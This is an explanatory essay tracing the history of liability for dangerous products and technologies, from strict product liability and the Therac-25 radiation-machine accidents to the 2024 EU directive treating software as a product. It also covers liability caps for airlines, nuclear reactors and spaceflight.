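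Traynor's view became law in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963). William Greenman was using a power tool his wife had given him as a lathe when a piece of wood flew out and struck him on the forehead. The manufacturer argued that he had not notified it of a breach of warranty within the time the law of sales required. Traynor, now writing for a unanimous court, replied that the claim did not depend on a warranty. A manufacturer was strictly liable if it sold a product for use without inspection and a defect in the product injured someone. In 1965 the American Law Institute, a private body whose summaries of the law carry great weight with judges, adopted much the same rule.

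The contract between buyer and seller therefore mattered much less. A year after *Greenman*, in *Vandermark v. Ford Motor Company*, Traynor held a car dealer strictly liable even though the sales contract had limited what the dealer would owe. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)*, an essay in the technology policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, regards overriding contracts as the central mistake of the period, because it stopped people from deciding between themselves who would bear which risk. That objection would be stronger if car buyers had been able to negotiate, but most, as the essay acknowledges, faced terms they could only take or leave.

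### The return towards fault

Strict liability suited a bottle with a hairline crack, because the crack departs from the manufacturer's own design. It was harder to apply once victims began to complain about the design itself. A power saw without a guard may be exactly what the designer intended. To call it defective, a court must decide what the designer should have done, which is close to asking whether the designer was negligent.

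Most American courts now weigh the risks of a design against its benefits. Suppose a guard would add $10 to the price of each of 100,000 saws, or $1 million in all. If it would prevent 20 injuries costing $100,000 each, the design without the guard causes $2 million of avoidable harm and is probably defective. If it would prevent only five, the avoidable harm is $500,000 and the design is acceptable. The five people who lose fingers then recover nothing, although the manufacturer could have insured against their injuries as easily as a bottler could.

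The American Law Institute went further in 1998 and recommended that anyone who challenges a design should have to show a reasonable alternative. Sharkey reports that few courts have adopted a test this demanding. When a warning is missing, most courts ask whether the manufacturer behaved reasonably. Manufacturers are still liable to far more people than they were before *MacPherson*, but for designs and warnings the standard has moved much of the way back to negligence.

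Hyperdimensional calls the whole episode a failure and blames it for soaring insurance premiums, missing diving boards and vaccine makers who left the market. The vaccine example is serious, because Congress had to set up a separate compensation scheme to keep manufacturers in business. But the essay treats several kinds of liability as one. It cites malpractice premiums that rose by 30 per cent a year, yet doctors provide services, and Sharkey explains that courts did not apply strict liability to service providers. A claim against a doctor required negligence both before and after the change. The essay also grants that the evidence on lives saved is mixed, which makes it hard to know what benefit the extra cost brought.

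### Owners, insurers and the design of cars

Responsibility for car accidents also extended to owners. In 1920 the Florida Supreme Court held that an owner who lends out a car is liable for the borrower's negligence, because a car on the road is a dangerous instrument. New York reached a similar result by statute in 1924. The Florida decision is one of the clearest cases of a court expanding someone's liability because a machine was dangerous. By contrast, an English court held in 1909 that motor buses were not dangerous enough for strict liability. Even in Florida, though, the victim had to show that the driver had been careless. In 2005 Congress partly reversed the trend by barring states from making car-rental companies liable merely because they own the vehicle.

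Holding a driver liable did little for the victim if the driver had no money. Massachusetts made liability insurance compulsory from 1927, and Britain did so under an Act of 1930. The Massachusetts minimum was $5,000 for each injured person, so the victim of a crippling accident could still be left without full compensation. But careful drivers' premiums now helped to compensate the victims of careless ones, and owners had to arrange insurance before taking a car onto the road.

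Later, some states moved closer to workers' compensation. Under no-fault schemes, which began in Massachusetts in 1971, a driver's own insurer pays the medical bills no matter who caused the crash, and in return the law limits the right to sue. Gifford argues that even in states without no-fault, insurers settle routine car claims by formulas that resemble it, regardless of what negligence law strictly requires.

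For most of this period, road safety campaigns concentrated on drivers. In the 1950s and 1960s, engineers and doctors who studied crashes argued that drivers would always make mistakes. Much of the injury, they said, came from a "second collision", when a body struck the steering column or dashboard, and the manufacturer controlled both. Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) brought the argument to the public. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate him, and its president had to apologise before a Senate subcommittee.

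In September 1966 Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which let the federal government set design standards for every new car and required manufacturers to tell owners about safety defects. The first standards took effect in 1968 and covered seat belts and steering columns that absorb the force of a crash, among other things. Compliance with the standards did not shield a manufacturer from lawsuits. In 1966 a federal appeals court had said that a car's intended purpose did not include collisions, but in 1968 another held, in *Larsen v. General Motors*, that a manufacturer must take reasonable care to protect people in a crash, even one it did not cause.

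It is hard to tell from death rates whether the Act saved lives. Federal figures show about 24 deaths for every 100 million miles driven in 1921, 5.5 in 1966 and 1.1 in 2019, an average fall of about 3 per cent a year both before and after 1966. Roads, emergency medicine and attitudes to drunk driving were also changing. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that safer cars had led people to drive more dangerously and that the net benefit was roughly nil.

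The case for the Act is stronger than those averages suggest. The death rate had been rising for five years before the Act, from 4.9 in 1961, and the earlier decline might not have resumed by itself. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which enforces the standards, later added up the effects of individual devices and estimated that vehicle safety technology saved about 613,000 lives between 1960 and 2012. That estimate deserves some scepticism because the agency was judging its own work, and manufacturers would have fitted some of the devices anyway. Seat belts account for more than half of the total, and they help only people who wear them. About one driver in seven did so in the early 1980s, before states began to require it. The death rates are therefore compatible with a large benefit from the Act, but they cannot establish one, and they do not show that making manufacturers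 responsible worked without help from drivers.

### Why software was different

By the 1970s, an American who lost a hand to a badly made machine could sue its manufacturer, whatever the sales contract said, but a company that lost a large sum because of a faulty program usually had no such right against the software firm. This was because licences limited the firm's liability, it was unclear whether a program counted as a product, and the law restricted claims for purely financial loss.

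Software vendors normally license copies of their programs instead of selling them. The licence typically supplies the program "as is", disclaims any promise that it will work, and limits damages to the price. M. A. Mortenson, a building contractor, used a program licensed from Timberline Software to prepare a bid for work on a Seattle hospital. The program had a bug, and the bid came out $1.95 million too low. Timberline already knew about the bug and had sent a corrected version to some other customers. In 2000 the Washington Supreme Court nevertheless enforced the licence, which limited Mortenson's claim to the fee it had paid.

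Licences explain only part of the lag, however. A licence doesn't bind a pedestrian or a hospital patient who never agreed to it, and American courts are reluctant to enforce its limits on liability when a consumer product injures somebody. But strict liability doesn't apply to services, so these victims face the question of whether software is a product or a service.

Courts distinguished products from services partly to protect professionals such as architects and accountants, whose work depends on judgement. They also tended to think of products as physical objects. A program fits neither category well, since millions of people may receive identical copies but it isn't a physical object. Judges have refused to treat ideas as products. In *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people picked mushrooms using an encyclopaedia, ate them and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court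 held that the publisher was not strictly liable for the book's contents, but suggested that software that fails to work as intended might be different.

Traynor himself helped create the limit on financial claims. In 1965 he refused to extend strict liability to a haulier's lost profits from a truck that bounced too violently to use. He reasoned that a manufacturer should be liable for physical injuries, but that a business can bargain for a warranty if it wants a machine to perform well. Most courts took a similar position, and most software failures cause financial losses but no physical injuries.

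These rules made some sense when a bug spoiled one contractor's bid, but they seem harder to defend when one bug causes many failures at once. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million computers within hours, by Microsoft's estimate, and grounded thousands of flights. Delta Air Lines put its loss at $500 million. CrowdStrike's lawyers replied that the contract capped the company's liability in the single-digit millions. In 2025 a Georgia judge let Delta proceed with claims including gross negligence, which contractual caps often do not cover. A small business that lost a day's trade and had no such claim was likely to bear the loss itself.

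### The Therac-25

Software has also killed people. The best-documented case is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by the state-owned Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Hospitals in the United States and Canada installed eleven of them. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave six patients massive overdoses, and three died from the radiation. Most of what is known about the accidents comes from *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), in which Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed them.

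The machine could treat a patient with a weak beam of electrons or with X-rays. To produce X-rays, it fired a beam about a hundred times stronger at a metal target, which stood between the beam and the patient. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each treatment. The danger was that the strong beam might fire without the target in place.

That happened twice at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, in the spring of 1986. In the first accident the operator, who was experienced and fast, typed "x" for X-rays, noticed her mistake and changed it to "e" for electrons. The program took about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets, and part of it did not register a correction finished within that time. The turntable moved to the electron position, but the beam was at X-ray strength. The screen displayed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not usefully explain. Because the machine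 often stopped over minor faults, the operator pressed a key to proceed, and the patient received a second burst. He died five months later. Three weeks after the first accident, the same fault burned another patient's face, and he also died.

The fatal accident at Yakima, Washington, in January 1987 had a different cause. During setup, the program repeatedly added one to a stored number and checked the turntable's position only if the result was not zero. The number could take only 256 values, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. If the operator pressed the "set" button at that instant, the beam could fire with the turntable in the wrong place.

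AECL's previous model, the Therac-20, contained the editing fault too. It had not hurt anyone, because separate hardware prevented the beam from firing when the settings disagreed. The company left that hardware out of the Therac-25 and relied on the software to do the same job. Its 1983 safety analysis assumed that the program contained no errors.

It is hard to say who was to blame. One programmer had written most of the software, but he had not decided to remove the hardware protection. The engineers who removed it trusted code that had seemed reliable for years. The Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices in the United States, had let the machine onto the market because it resembled earlier ones. On the day of the first Tyler accident, the hospital's video link to the treatment room was unplugged and the intercom was broken, so the operator could not see or hear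 the patient.

AECL's managers have the least excuse. After the earlier accidents, they insisted that an overdose was impossible and did not warn other hospitals properly. After the first accident at Tyler, AECL suggested that the patient might have had an electric shock. The hospital's own physicist and the operator eventually worked out how to reproduce the "Malfunction 54" error. Regulators declared the machine defective and made AECL restore independent hardware protection. The patients and families who sued settled out of court, so no judge decided how to divide the responsibility.

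### Four barriers to accountability

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996) uses the Therac-25 to explain why nobody seems to answer for the harm computers do. It identifies four barriers to accountability.

The problem of many hands, already seen in the Zeebrugge ferry case, is worse in software because a program may combine modules from several teams and run on equipment from other companies. Blame was hard to divide even in the Therac-25 case, which involved only a few people.

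Nissenbaum's second barrier was the belief that bugs are inevitable. Programmers know that any large program contains errors, so they tend to regard a harmful one as bad luck. She did not deny that perfect software is out of reach, but she argued that this fact was used to excuse too much. Nobody could have promised a Therac-25 program without bugs, but AECL could have left the hardware protection in place for that reason.

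People also blame the computer. The machine performed the last act before the harm, often in a job that a person used to do, so "the computer made a mistake" sounds like a complete explanation, and the inquiry ends before anyone asks who decided to trust the computer. Nissenbaum called another barrier "ownership without liability". In their licences, software companies claimed every right of an owner over their programs but disclaimed the responsibilities that usually come with owning something dangerous.

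Nissenbaum wanted the profession to set clear standards of care, so that programmers could not excuse themselves by saying that bugs are inevitable. She also favoured strict liability for producers of consumer software and of programs that affect many people. But she distinguished liability from accountability, because a company can pay compensation without explaining anything, as the secret settlements over the Therac-25 illustrate.

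In 2022, Cooper and colleagues re-examined the four barriers in machine learning, where a system derives its behaviour from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. They found that all four had grown. The many hands now include the people who collect and label data and the developers of models that other companies adapt. A bug is harder to define, because a system that is right 97 per cent of the time is working as designed when it gets the other 3 per cent wrong. Developers can describe those errors as a statistical fact about the model, even though somebody decided that 97 per cent was good enough to release.

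Blaming the computer is also easier when the system appears to make decisions, and companies still claim ownership of models while disclaiming responsibility for what the models do. But older software was never as transparent as it can look in hindsight. The people who used the Therac-25 could not see its eight-second fault, and it took a determined physicist to find it.

### The European directive

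The European Union has now removed several of these obstacles. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 and states that software is a product, whether it comes on a device or through the cloud. The software's developer counts as a manufacturer and is strictly liable for its defects. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires.

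The directive also prevents a manufacturer from using a licence or any other contract to limit or exclude its liability to an injured person under these rules, and national law may not cap that liability. If several companies are liable for the same harm, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them, and the companies settle their shares afterwards. This resolves the financial side of the problem of many hands.

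A car maker could once say that it no longer controlled a car after the sale, but software companies can change a product for years afterwards. Under the directive, they remain liable for defects introduced by an update or developed as a system learns, provided the software is still within their control. They are also liable if a product becomes unsafe because they failed to supply a necessary security update. A manufacturer owes no less when a hacker contributed to the harm, but it may owe less if the user was careless, for example by ignoring an update that would have prevented the harm.

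The injured person must still prove the defect, the harm and the link between them, but can ask the court to order the company to disclose evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It can make a similar presumption if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the injured person shows that a defect is likely. The company may rebut it. In 1838 Congress gave steamboat passengers a presumption for much the same reason.

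The Therac-25 was a machine, so it would have counted as a product under the old rules too. The directive matters more for standalone programs. In 2000 and 2001, a hospital in Panama overdosed 28 cancer patients after staff entered data into a treatment-planning program in a way that the program accepted but that caused it to miscalculate. Prosecutors charged the physicists who used the program. Under the new European rules, patients in a similar case could sue the program's developer and ask the court to decide whether the staff's way of entering the data was a foreseeable use.

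The rules have large exclusions. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property or loss of data. Property and data used for business are mostly not covered. Purely financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not create liability by themselves, so Mortenson's spoiled bid and Delta's cancelled flights would not qualify. Free software that developers share outside a business is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for its defects. A manufacturer is also not liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless a member state has removed this defence. AECL could hardly have relied on it, because a hospital physicist found the fault.

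The original text applied the rules to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected this to "after 8 December", so the rules also cover products placed on the market on the 9th. Older products remain under the 1985 rules, and Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) predicts that the two systems will run side by side for about ten years.

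National parliaments also had to turn the directive into their own law by 9 December, and many were late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's late-summer survey, counted three that had finished: Hungary in December 2025, Lithuania in June 2026 and Croatia in July. Germany followed on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) lists only Hungary and Croatia as complete. It is dated November but describes the deadline as two months away, so its count probably predates the German law. It also lists Lithuania as having only started, which conflicts with Reed Smith's record of a numbered Act passed in June.

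That makes at least four of the 27. The Netherlands and Slovakia expected to adopt their laws in the autumn. As late as 4 December, Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Ireland had not published a draft, although the responsible department said it would meet the deadline. The delay matters to victims because a directive binds governments, and an individual cannot normally enforce it against a private company until national law implements it.

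The laws will also differ somewhat. Finland's draft has no defence for undiscoverable defects, while Germany and most other states with drafts keep that defence, according to Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (2025, updated August 2026). Germany will let courts demand evidence from suppliers and regulators who are not parties to the case. In Britain, which is no longer bound by EU directives, the Law Commission proposed in October 2026 to treat software and AI systems as products, but its final report is not due until late 2027 (Legal 500, *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”*, 2026).

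### American courts and the meaning of "product"

The United States has no equivalent statute, although some bills in Congress would declare AI systems to be products. Judges decide case by case, and they disagree. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020) a mother sued over a program that New Jersey courts used to assess whether defendants were safe to release before trial. A man released after such an assessment had allegedly murdered her son. A federal appeals court held that the program was not a product under New Jersey law, because it was neither a physical article nor similar to one, and because it supplied information and recommendations.

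In the litigation over social media and children, two courts in California reached opposite answers on product liability within about a month. In October 2023 a state judge rejected product liability claims against the platforms but let a negligence claim continue. In November a federal judge in Oakland considered whether each feature resembled something physical, and declined to decide whether a whole platform was a product. She held that parental controls and age checks could count as products, since a parent might equally complain about a medicine bottle without a childproof cap.

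Sharkey would prefer judges to ask whether a technology exposes society to grave and widespread harm. In her view, the scale of the harm AI can do justifies calling it a product. This test would tie accountability to harm more directly than any rule since Cardozo's "thing of danger", but it could disadvantage people injured by a product that few others use. Only eleven Therac-25s existed, for example. If a similar fault appeared today in a specialised program used by a dozen hospitals, its victims might have a weaker claim than the users of a popular app, although their injuries were worse. Traynor's reasons for strict liability, that the maker can prevent the defect and the victim cannot detect it, would cover both groups.

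In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida applied the feature-by-feature approach to a chatbot. Megan Garcia had sued Character Technologies after her fourteen-year-old son, who had used its chatbots heavily, killed himself. The judge allowed product liability claims about the design of the app, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not claims about the ideas and expressions in the conversations. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before an appeals court could decide whether a chatbot's design can be separated from its words.

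## What happened when one accident could cost more than anyone could pay?

Buick could easily afford to compensate one injured driver. An airline in the 1920s could not be sure of surviving the claims from a single crash, and no electricity company could have paid for the worst nuclear reactor accident engineers could imagine. A company that cannot pay for the harm it causes is judgment-proof, like the coachman who was not worth suing. Making it liable for more may neither help the victims nor make it more careful.

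### The judgment-proof problem

Suppose a firm worth $10 billion runs a plant with a 1 per cent chance each year of an accident that would cost other people $100 billion. A precaution costing $300 million a year would halve that chance, cutting the expected harm from $1 billion a year to $500 million. The firm ought to take the precaution because it would save society more than it costs.

But even if a court orders the firm to pay the full $100 billion, it can lose only the $10 billion it has. Its expected liability is therefore $100 million a year, and the precaution reduces this to $50 million. A firm that cares only about money will not spend $300 million to save $50 million.

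*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the general analysis, extending a simpler model by J. S. Summers. A firm that can't pay for the harm it does may take too little care, and it may also engage in an activity that it should avoid altogether. If the plant makes a profit of $400 million a year, the firm will keep it running even though it does an average of $1 billion of harm a year. Baron Bramwell wanted liability to close businesses like this, but it can't if the owner expects to pay only a tenth of the damage.

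In Shavell's model, this problem is less severe under negligence than under strict liability. A firm that takes reasonable care owes nothing under negligence, whereas under strict liability it only becomes less likely to have to pay. A larger firm, worth $40 billion, with the same plant would have an expected liability of $400 million a year. If the courts treat the precaution as reasonable care, the firm will spend $300 million on it under negligence, because that avoids the whole $400 million. Under strict liability it will not, because the same spending saves only $200 million. The $10 billion firm would not take the precaution under either rule.

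Shavell assumed that taking care takes effort but not money. MacMinn (2002) argued in *On the Judgment Proof Problem* that if care does cost money, strict liability can produce more of it than negligence. A firm that goes bankrupt would have lost that money anyway, so spending it on safety costs the firm less than the full price. This makes little difference when accidents are rare. In the example, it lowers the effective cost of the $300 million precaution by only about $1.5 million.

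In the model, every accident also does the same amount of harm, victims can do nothing to prevent it, and the firm loses nothing else. Real accidents destroy plants and frighten away customers, and managers may fear prison. A firm may also fear bankruptcy enough to spend more on safety than it would save on average. These are all reasons to expect more care than in the example, but they would have to make safety worth six times as much to the firm to change its decision.

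Insurance is a remedy, but the firm won't voluntarily buy enough, because full cover would cost at least $1 billion a year and nine-tenths of that would pay for losses the victims would otherwise bear. Governments can make insurance compulsory, as many do for drivers and as some scholars now propose for AI developers. If the insurer can check whether the firm has taken the precaution, it can offer a $500 million discount for doing so, and the firm will then take the precaution.

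If the insurer can't check how careful a firm is, the firm pays the same premium either way. Compulsory insurance can then make the firm less careful than it would be uninsured, because its own assets are no longer at stake. Shavell's *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance as solutions to the judgment-proof problem* (2005) found that in this case it may be better to let only firms with enough assets engage in the activity. But that rule also excludes some small firms whose work would do more good than harm.

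The remaining option is to regulate safety directly. An inspector who knows what precautions are needed can order them however poor the firm is. But a firm that obeys still doesn't pay for the accidents that happen anyway, so it may keep running a plant that society would be better off without.

A liability cap can create the same problem in a firm with plenty of money. If the law limits liability to $10 billion, a firm worth $200 billion has no more reason to take the precaution than one worth $10 billion. Governments still adopted caps for two of the most dangerous technologies of the twentieth century.

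### Airlines

In the 1920s many airlines required passengers to give up the right to sue, and courts often enforced these terms. Where passengers could sue, the law varied by country, and a bad crash could ruin a small company. The *Warsaw Convention*, a 1929 treaty, replaced these waivers and differing national laws with one set of rules for international flights.

An airline was liable if a passenger died or was injured in an accident on board or while getting on or off. The passenger did not have to prove negligence. The airline could avoid liability only by proving that it had taken all necessary measures to prevent the harm, or that it could not have taken them. Any term in a ticket that excluded this liability, or reduced it below the treaty's limit, was void.

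In return, the airline owed no more than 125,000 gold francs for each passenger. The U.S. Department of Justice's Supreme Court brief in *El Al v. Tsui Yuan Tseng* put this at about $4,900 in 1929, a low sum even then. A family that lost $50,000 in future earnings could recover less than a tenth of it. The cap did not apply if the airline caused the harm by wilful misconduct or let the passenger board without a ticket, since the ticket was supposed to give notice of the treaty's rules. In *Eastern Airlines v. Floyd* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court concluded that the countries involved had cared more about helping a young industry grow than about compensating passengers in full.

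Passengers also gave up claims under local law. In 1993 security staff in New York took Tsui Yuan Tseng aside before a flight to Tel Aviv, made her lower her jeans and searched her for fifteen minutes. She said the search had traumatised her, and sued the airline for assault and false imprisonment. Because she had no bodily injury, she could recover nothing under the treaty. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *El Al Israel Airlines, Ltd. v. Tsui Yuan Tseng* (1999) that she could not sue under New York law either. The Court reasoned that if passengers could use local law whenever they could recover nothing under the treaty, airlines would face unlimited claims in some cases and could not protect themselves by contract.

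The cap rose slowly. A 1955 amendment doubled it. In 1966, after the United States had threatened to leave the treaty, airlines serving the country agreed to pay up to $75,000 per passenger regardless of fault.

The Montreal Convention of 1999 abolished the cap for death and bodily injury. An airline is now strictly liable for proven losses up to a threshold, although it may owe less if the passenger was careless. Above the threshold there is no limit, but the airline owes nothing more if it proves that it was not negligent or that somebody else was wholly to blame. The threshold was originally 100,000 special drawing rights, a unit based on several currencies. In December 2024 it rose to 151,880, or about $202,500 according to *International air travel liability limits set to increase, enhancing customer compensation* (2024), a notice from ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency. A family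 with $2 million in proven losses can therefore count on about a tenth of that, and will receive the rest unless the airline proves that it was not at fault.

People on the ground had stronger rights from the start. In 1822 a New York court made a balloonist who had come down in a neighbour's vegetable garden pay for all of the damage, even though the crowd that rushed in after him had trampled more vegetables than the balloon did. A British Act of 1920 stopped landowners from suing over aircraft that merely flew overhead at a reasonable height. In exchange, it made the aircraft's owner strictly liable, with no cap, for damage to people and property below. Many American states adopted a similar rule in the 1920s, though most later returned to negligence as flying became ordinary.

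It makes sense to treat passengers differently from people on the ground, because a passenger chooses to fly and can buy personal insurance, while a farmer whose barn is under the flight path has made no such choice. Blackburn had used much the same reasoning to distinguish a reservoir's neighbours from people who use the highway. Countries also tried to cap liability for damage on the ground. A treaty signed in Rome in 1952 combined strict liability with a limit based on the aircraft's weight, but the United States and Britain never ratified it.

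The attacks of 11 September 2001 caused so much damage on the ground that the loss threatened to bankrupt the airline industry. The airlines' liability had not been capped in advance, but within eleven days Congress limited it to the insurance they had carried. Congress also covered much of the loss through a public fund, which paid about $7 billion to the injured and the families of the dead. Those who accepted the money gave up most of their rights to sue. Insurers were meanwhile cancelling airlines' cover against war and terrorism damage on the ground, and governments had to provide it so that planes could keep flying.

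### Nuclear power

In the 1950s the American government wanted private companies to build nuclear power stations, but the companies and their suppliers feared that an accident would ruin them. In March 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission published an estimate of what might happen if a large reactor released much of its radioactive material near a city. In the worst case, which the commission considered extremely unlikely, 3,400 people would die and property damage would reach $7 billion. Insurers had almost no past accidents from which to calculate a premium, and would cover only $60 million for each reactor.

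Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act that September. Reactor owners had to buy the $60 million of insurance, and the government would pay up to another $500 million. Nobody would owe anything beyond that combined $560 million, which was 8 per cent of the property damage in the worst case.

In 1975 Congress began to replace the government's share with money from the industry. The sums below come from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, dated July 2025, when the scheme included 95 reactors.

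| Layer | Who pays | Most they would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Site insurance | The private insurer of the site where the accident happened | $500 million |
| Pooled payments | The owners of all 95 reactors, up to about $158 million for each reactor | About $15 billion |
| Surcharge | The same owners, up to 5 per cent more, if a court finds that the first two layers may not be enough | About $750 million |
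| Disaster relief | Whoever Congress decides should pay | No fixed sum |

The first three layers total a little over $16 billion, which is the cap. Beyond that, Congress has promised only to consider whether victims need more help. It might vote for full compensation or for none. The original Act was supposed to last ten years, but Congress has renewed it repeatedly, most recently in 2024, when it extended the Act to the end of 2065.

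Suppose an accident causes $4.5 billion of harm off the site. The site's insurer pays the first $500 million. The owners of 95 reactors split the other $4 billion equally, at about $42 million per reactor. Owners pay only after an accident has used up the site's insurance, which is why lawyers call these payments retrospective premiums (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Owners can pay in annual instalments.

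The owner of the reactor that failed therefore pays no more into the pool for that reactor than a careful owner pays for each of its own. The pool gives victims access to far more money than most single owners could raise, but equal payments are a weak deterrent. The owner's strongest financial reason to prevent a meltdown is probably to avoid losing its own power station. Insurance covers part of that loss too, because federal rules require at least $1.06 billion of separate cover at each site for stabilising and cleaning up the plant.

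Pooling the cost of accidents also gives each owner some reason to care how the others run their reactors. After the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the industry set up its own organisation to inspect plants and privately criticise badly run ones. The shared cost was part of the motive, but the owners were probably more afraid that another accident would turn the public against all of them.

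Price-Anderson also makes liability easier to establish. According to the Congressional Research Service (2018), owners take on all liability to the public for a nuclear accident and must waive most of their legal defences. The waiver applies only if regulators declare the release serious enough, and they decided that the release at Three Mile Island was not. Insurers still paid quickly. They gave evacuated families money for living expenses and asked them to return what they didn't spend, and families returned several thousand dollars. Insurers also replaced lost wages for more than 600 individuals and families. In total they paid about $71 million, including legal costs, roughly half of the cover available at the time. The last lawsuit ended in 2003.

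Most other countries with nuclear power follow one of two treaties, the Paris Convention of 1960 or the Vienna Convention of 1963, or have national laws based on similar principles. The plant's operator is strictly liable, must carry insurance, and is normally the only party that victims can sue, even if a supplier's defective valve caused the accident. The treaties set a minimum for the operator's liability, and countries may cap it. The Paris minimum has been €700 million since 2022, with public money available above it.

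This arrangement, known as channelling, solves the problem of many hands for payment. Victims don't have to work out which of a hundred contractors made the fatal mistake, and the contractors don't each have to insure against the same accident. But channelling also shields manufacturers, whom American courts had exposed to lawsuits since *MacPherson*, and so gives them one less reason to prevent accidents. After India's 2010 nuclear law let operators recover money from suppliers of defective equipment, foreign manufacturers became reluctant to sell reactors there. In the United States, victims may sue a supplier, but the owner's insurance and the pool pay the claim, so the result is similar to channelling.

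The system came under much greater strain in Japan. Japanese law made nuclear operators strictly liable with no cap, but required only 120 billion yen of insurance or other security for each site. After the 2011 accident at Fukushima, the government estimated the total cost, including decontamination and dismantling the reactors, at more than 20 trillion yen. The operator, Tokyo Electric Power, could not pay. The government set up a fund to advance it the money for compensation, which the company and the other nuclear operators would repay over decades. It also took majority control of the company in 2012. Thousands of people sued the firms that had built the reactors, but a Tokyo court dismissed the case because only the operator could be liable.

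As Shavell's model implies, unlimited liability didn't make Tokyo Electric able to pay. But it meant that the company still owed compensation after its insurance ran out, and that its shareholders lost most of their investment. A low cap would have released the company from most of that debt and left the victims dependent on a new decision by parliament.

### Spaceflight

The early space programmes belonged to governments, which seldom go bankrupt but are very hard for foreign victims to sue. The Liability Convention of 1972 let the victims' own government make the claim for them. A state that launches a spacecraft, pays for the launch or provides the launch site is strictly liable for damage on the ground or to aircraft in flight. The treaty sets no cap on compensation, and if two states launch something together, the victim's state can claim the full amount from either.

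For collisions in space, a state is liable only if it or people it is responsible for were at fault. Aviation law makes a similar distinction. Everyone with a satellite has chosen to accept the danger of putting it in space, but a fisherman hit by a falling fuel tank did not choose to take that risk.

Countries have tested the treaty only once. In January 1978 Cosmos 954, a Soviet reconnaissance satellite powered by a small nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris across the tundra. Nobody was hurt. Canadian and American teams searched for months, and Canada spent about C$14 million. It claimed C$6 million from the Soviet Union, counting only the extra costs the crash had caused. In 1981 the Soviet government paid C$3 million without admitting liability.

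Canada did not have to prove that Soviet engineers had been careless, which would have been nearly impossible with a secret military satellite. But the treaty defines damage as death, injury or harm to property, and the Soviet Union could argue that debris on empty land had caused none of these. The settlement left that question open. The treaty also has no court that can compel payment. If negotiations fail, either side can demand a claims commission, but its decision is binding only if both have agreed to be bound. Canada recovered half of its claim after three years of diplomacy, even though no one disputed where the debris came from.

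The Soviet Union had not joined any equivalent treaty for nuclear power stations, and it paid foreign governments nothing after fallout from Chernobyl contaminated farmland across Europe in 1986.

When private companies began launching rockets, spaceflight faced the judgment-proof problem, in which an accident could cost more than the company responsible could pay. A 1988 American law required a launch company to insure against the largest loss to outsiders that regulators considered reasonably likely, up to $500 million. The government promised to cover roughly the next $1.5 billion, adjusted for inflation, if Congress approved the money. The company was liable for anything above that.

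### Whether caps subsidise danger

A similar bargain recurs through much of this history. Either the victim no longer has to prove negligence, or the defendant has to disprove it. In exchange, the law limits what the defendant must pay, and the state may cover some of the rest. Officials also inspect the machine before anyone uses it. Workers' compensation had already offered employers certainty in return for liability without fault.

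The new schemes kept to this bargain unevenly. The Warsaw Convention left the loss above the cap with the passengers, not the state. The Space Liability Convention has no cap at all, because the state itself is the defendant. The schemes were most consistent about inspection, which a government has a particular reason to carry out when it may have to pay for an accident. A 1919 treaty already required aircraft on international flights to have a certificate of airworthiness. American reactors need a federal licence, and since 1967 the Outer Space Treaty has required governments to authorise and supervise private companies in space.

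Critics of Price-Anderson, as EBSCO summarises them, say that the cap is a public subsidy that gives nuclear power an unfair advantage over other sources of energy. If an owner does not pay for the worst accidents, its electricity looks cheaper than it is. The size of the subsidy is very uncertain because it depends on how likely the worst accidents are, and nobody has enough experience of them to know. In 1990 the economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated it at about $22 million a year for each reactor. Eight years later Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected their method and got about a tenth of that.

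The second criticism is that caps make accidents more likely. In 1977 a federal judge in North Carolina struck down the Price-Anderson cap, partly because he thought it encouraged irresponsibility about safety. The Supreme Court reversed him the next year in *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group*, reasoning that nuclear plants had to pass a demanding licensing process and that an accident would cost the owner dearly regardless of what it owed the public. The Court's first reason means that inspectors must prevent much of the carelessness that liability would normally deter, so the cap's safety depends on how competent they are.

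Defenders of caps answer that without them there would be no insurance and no certain payment. They are right that even unlimited liability is limited in practice by what a firm can pay. The victims of the $10 billion firm would collect at most $10 billion plus any insurance it had, and they might wait years for a bankruptcy court to divide the money. The American pool could pay them about $16 billion.

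However, this is an argument for compulsory insurance and pooling, neither of which requires a cap on liability. Insurers need a limit on each policy so that they know the most they can lose, but the law can still hold the owner liable for the rest. Germany made its reactor operators liable without limit in 1985 and later required them to arrange €2.5 billion of cover, most of it through a pool. Switzerland also abandoned its cap in the 1980s. Existing reactors in both countries kept running for decades afterwards, but neither country ordered new ones, so these cases don't prove that investors would build reactors under unlimited liability.

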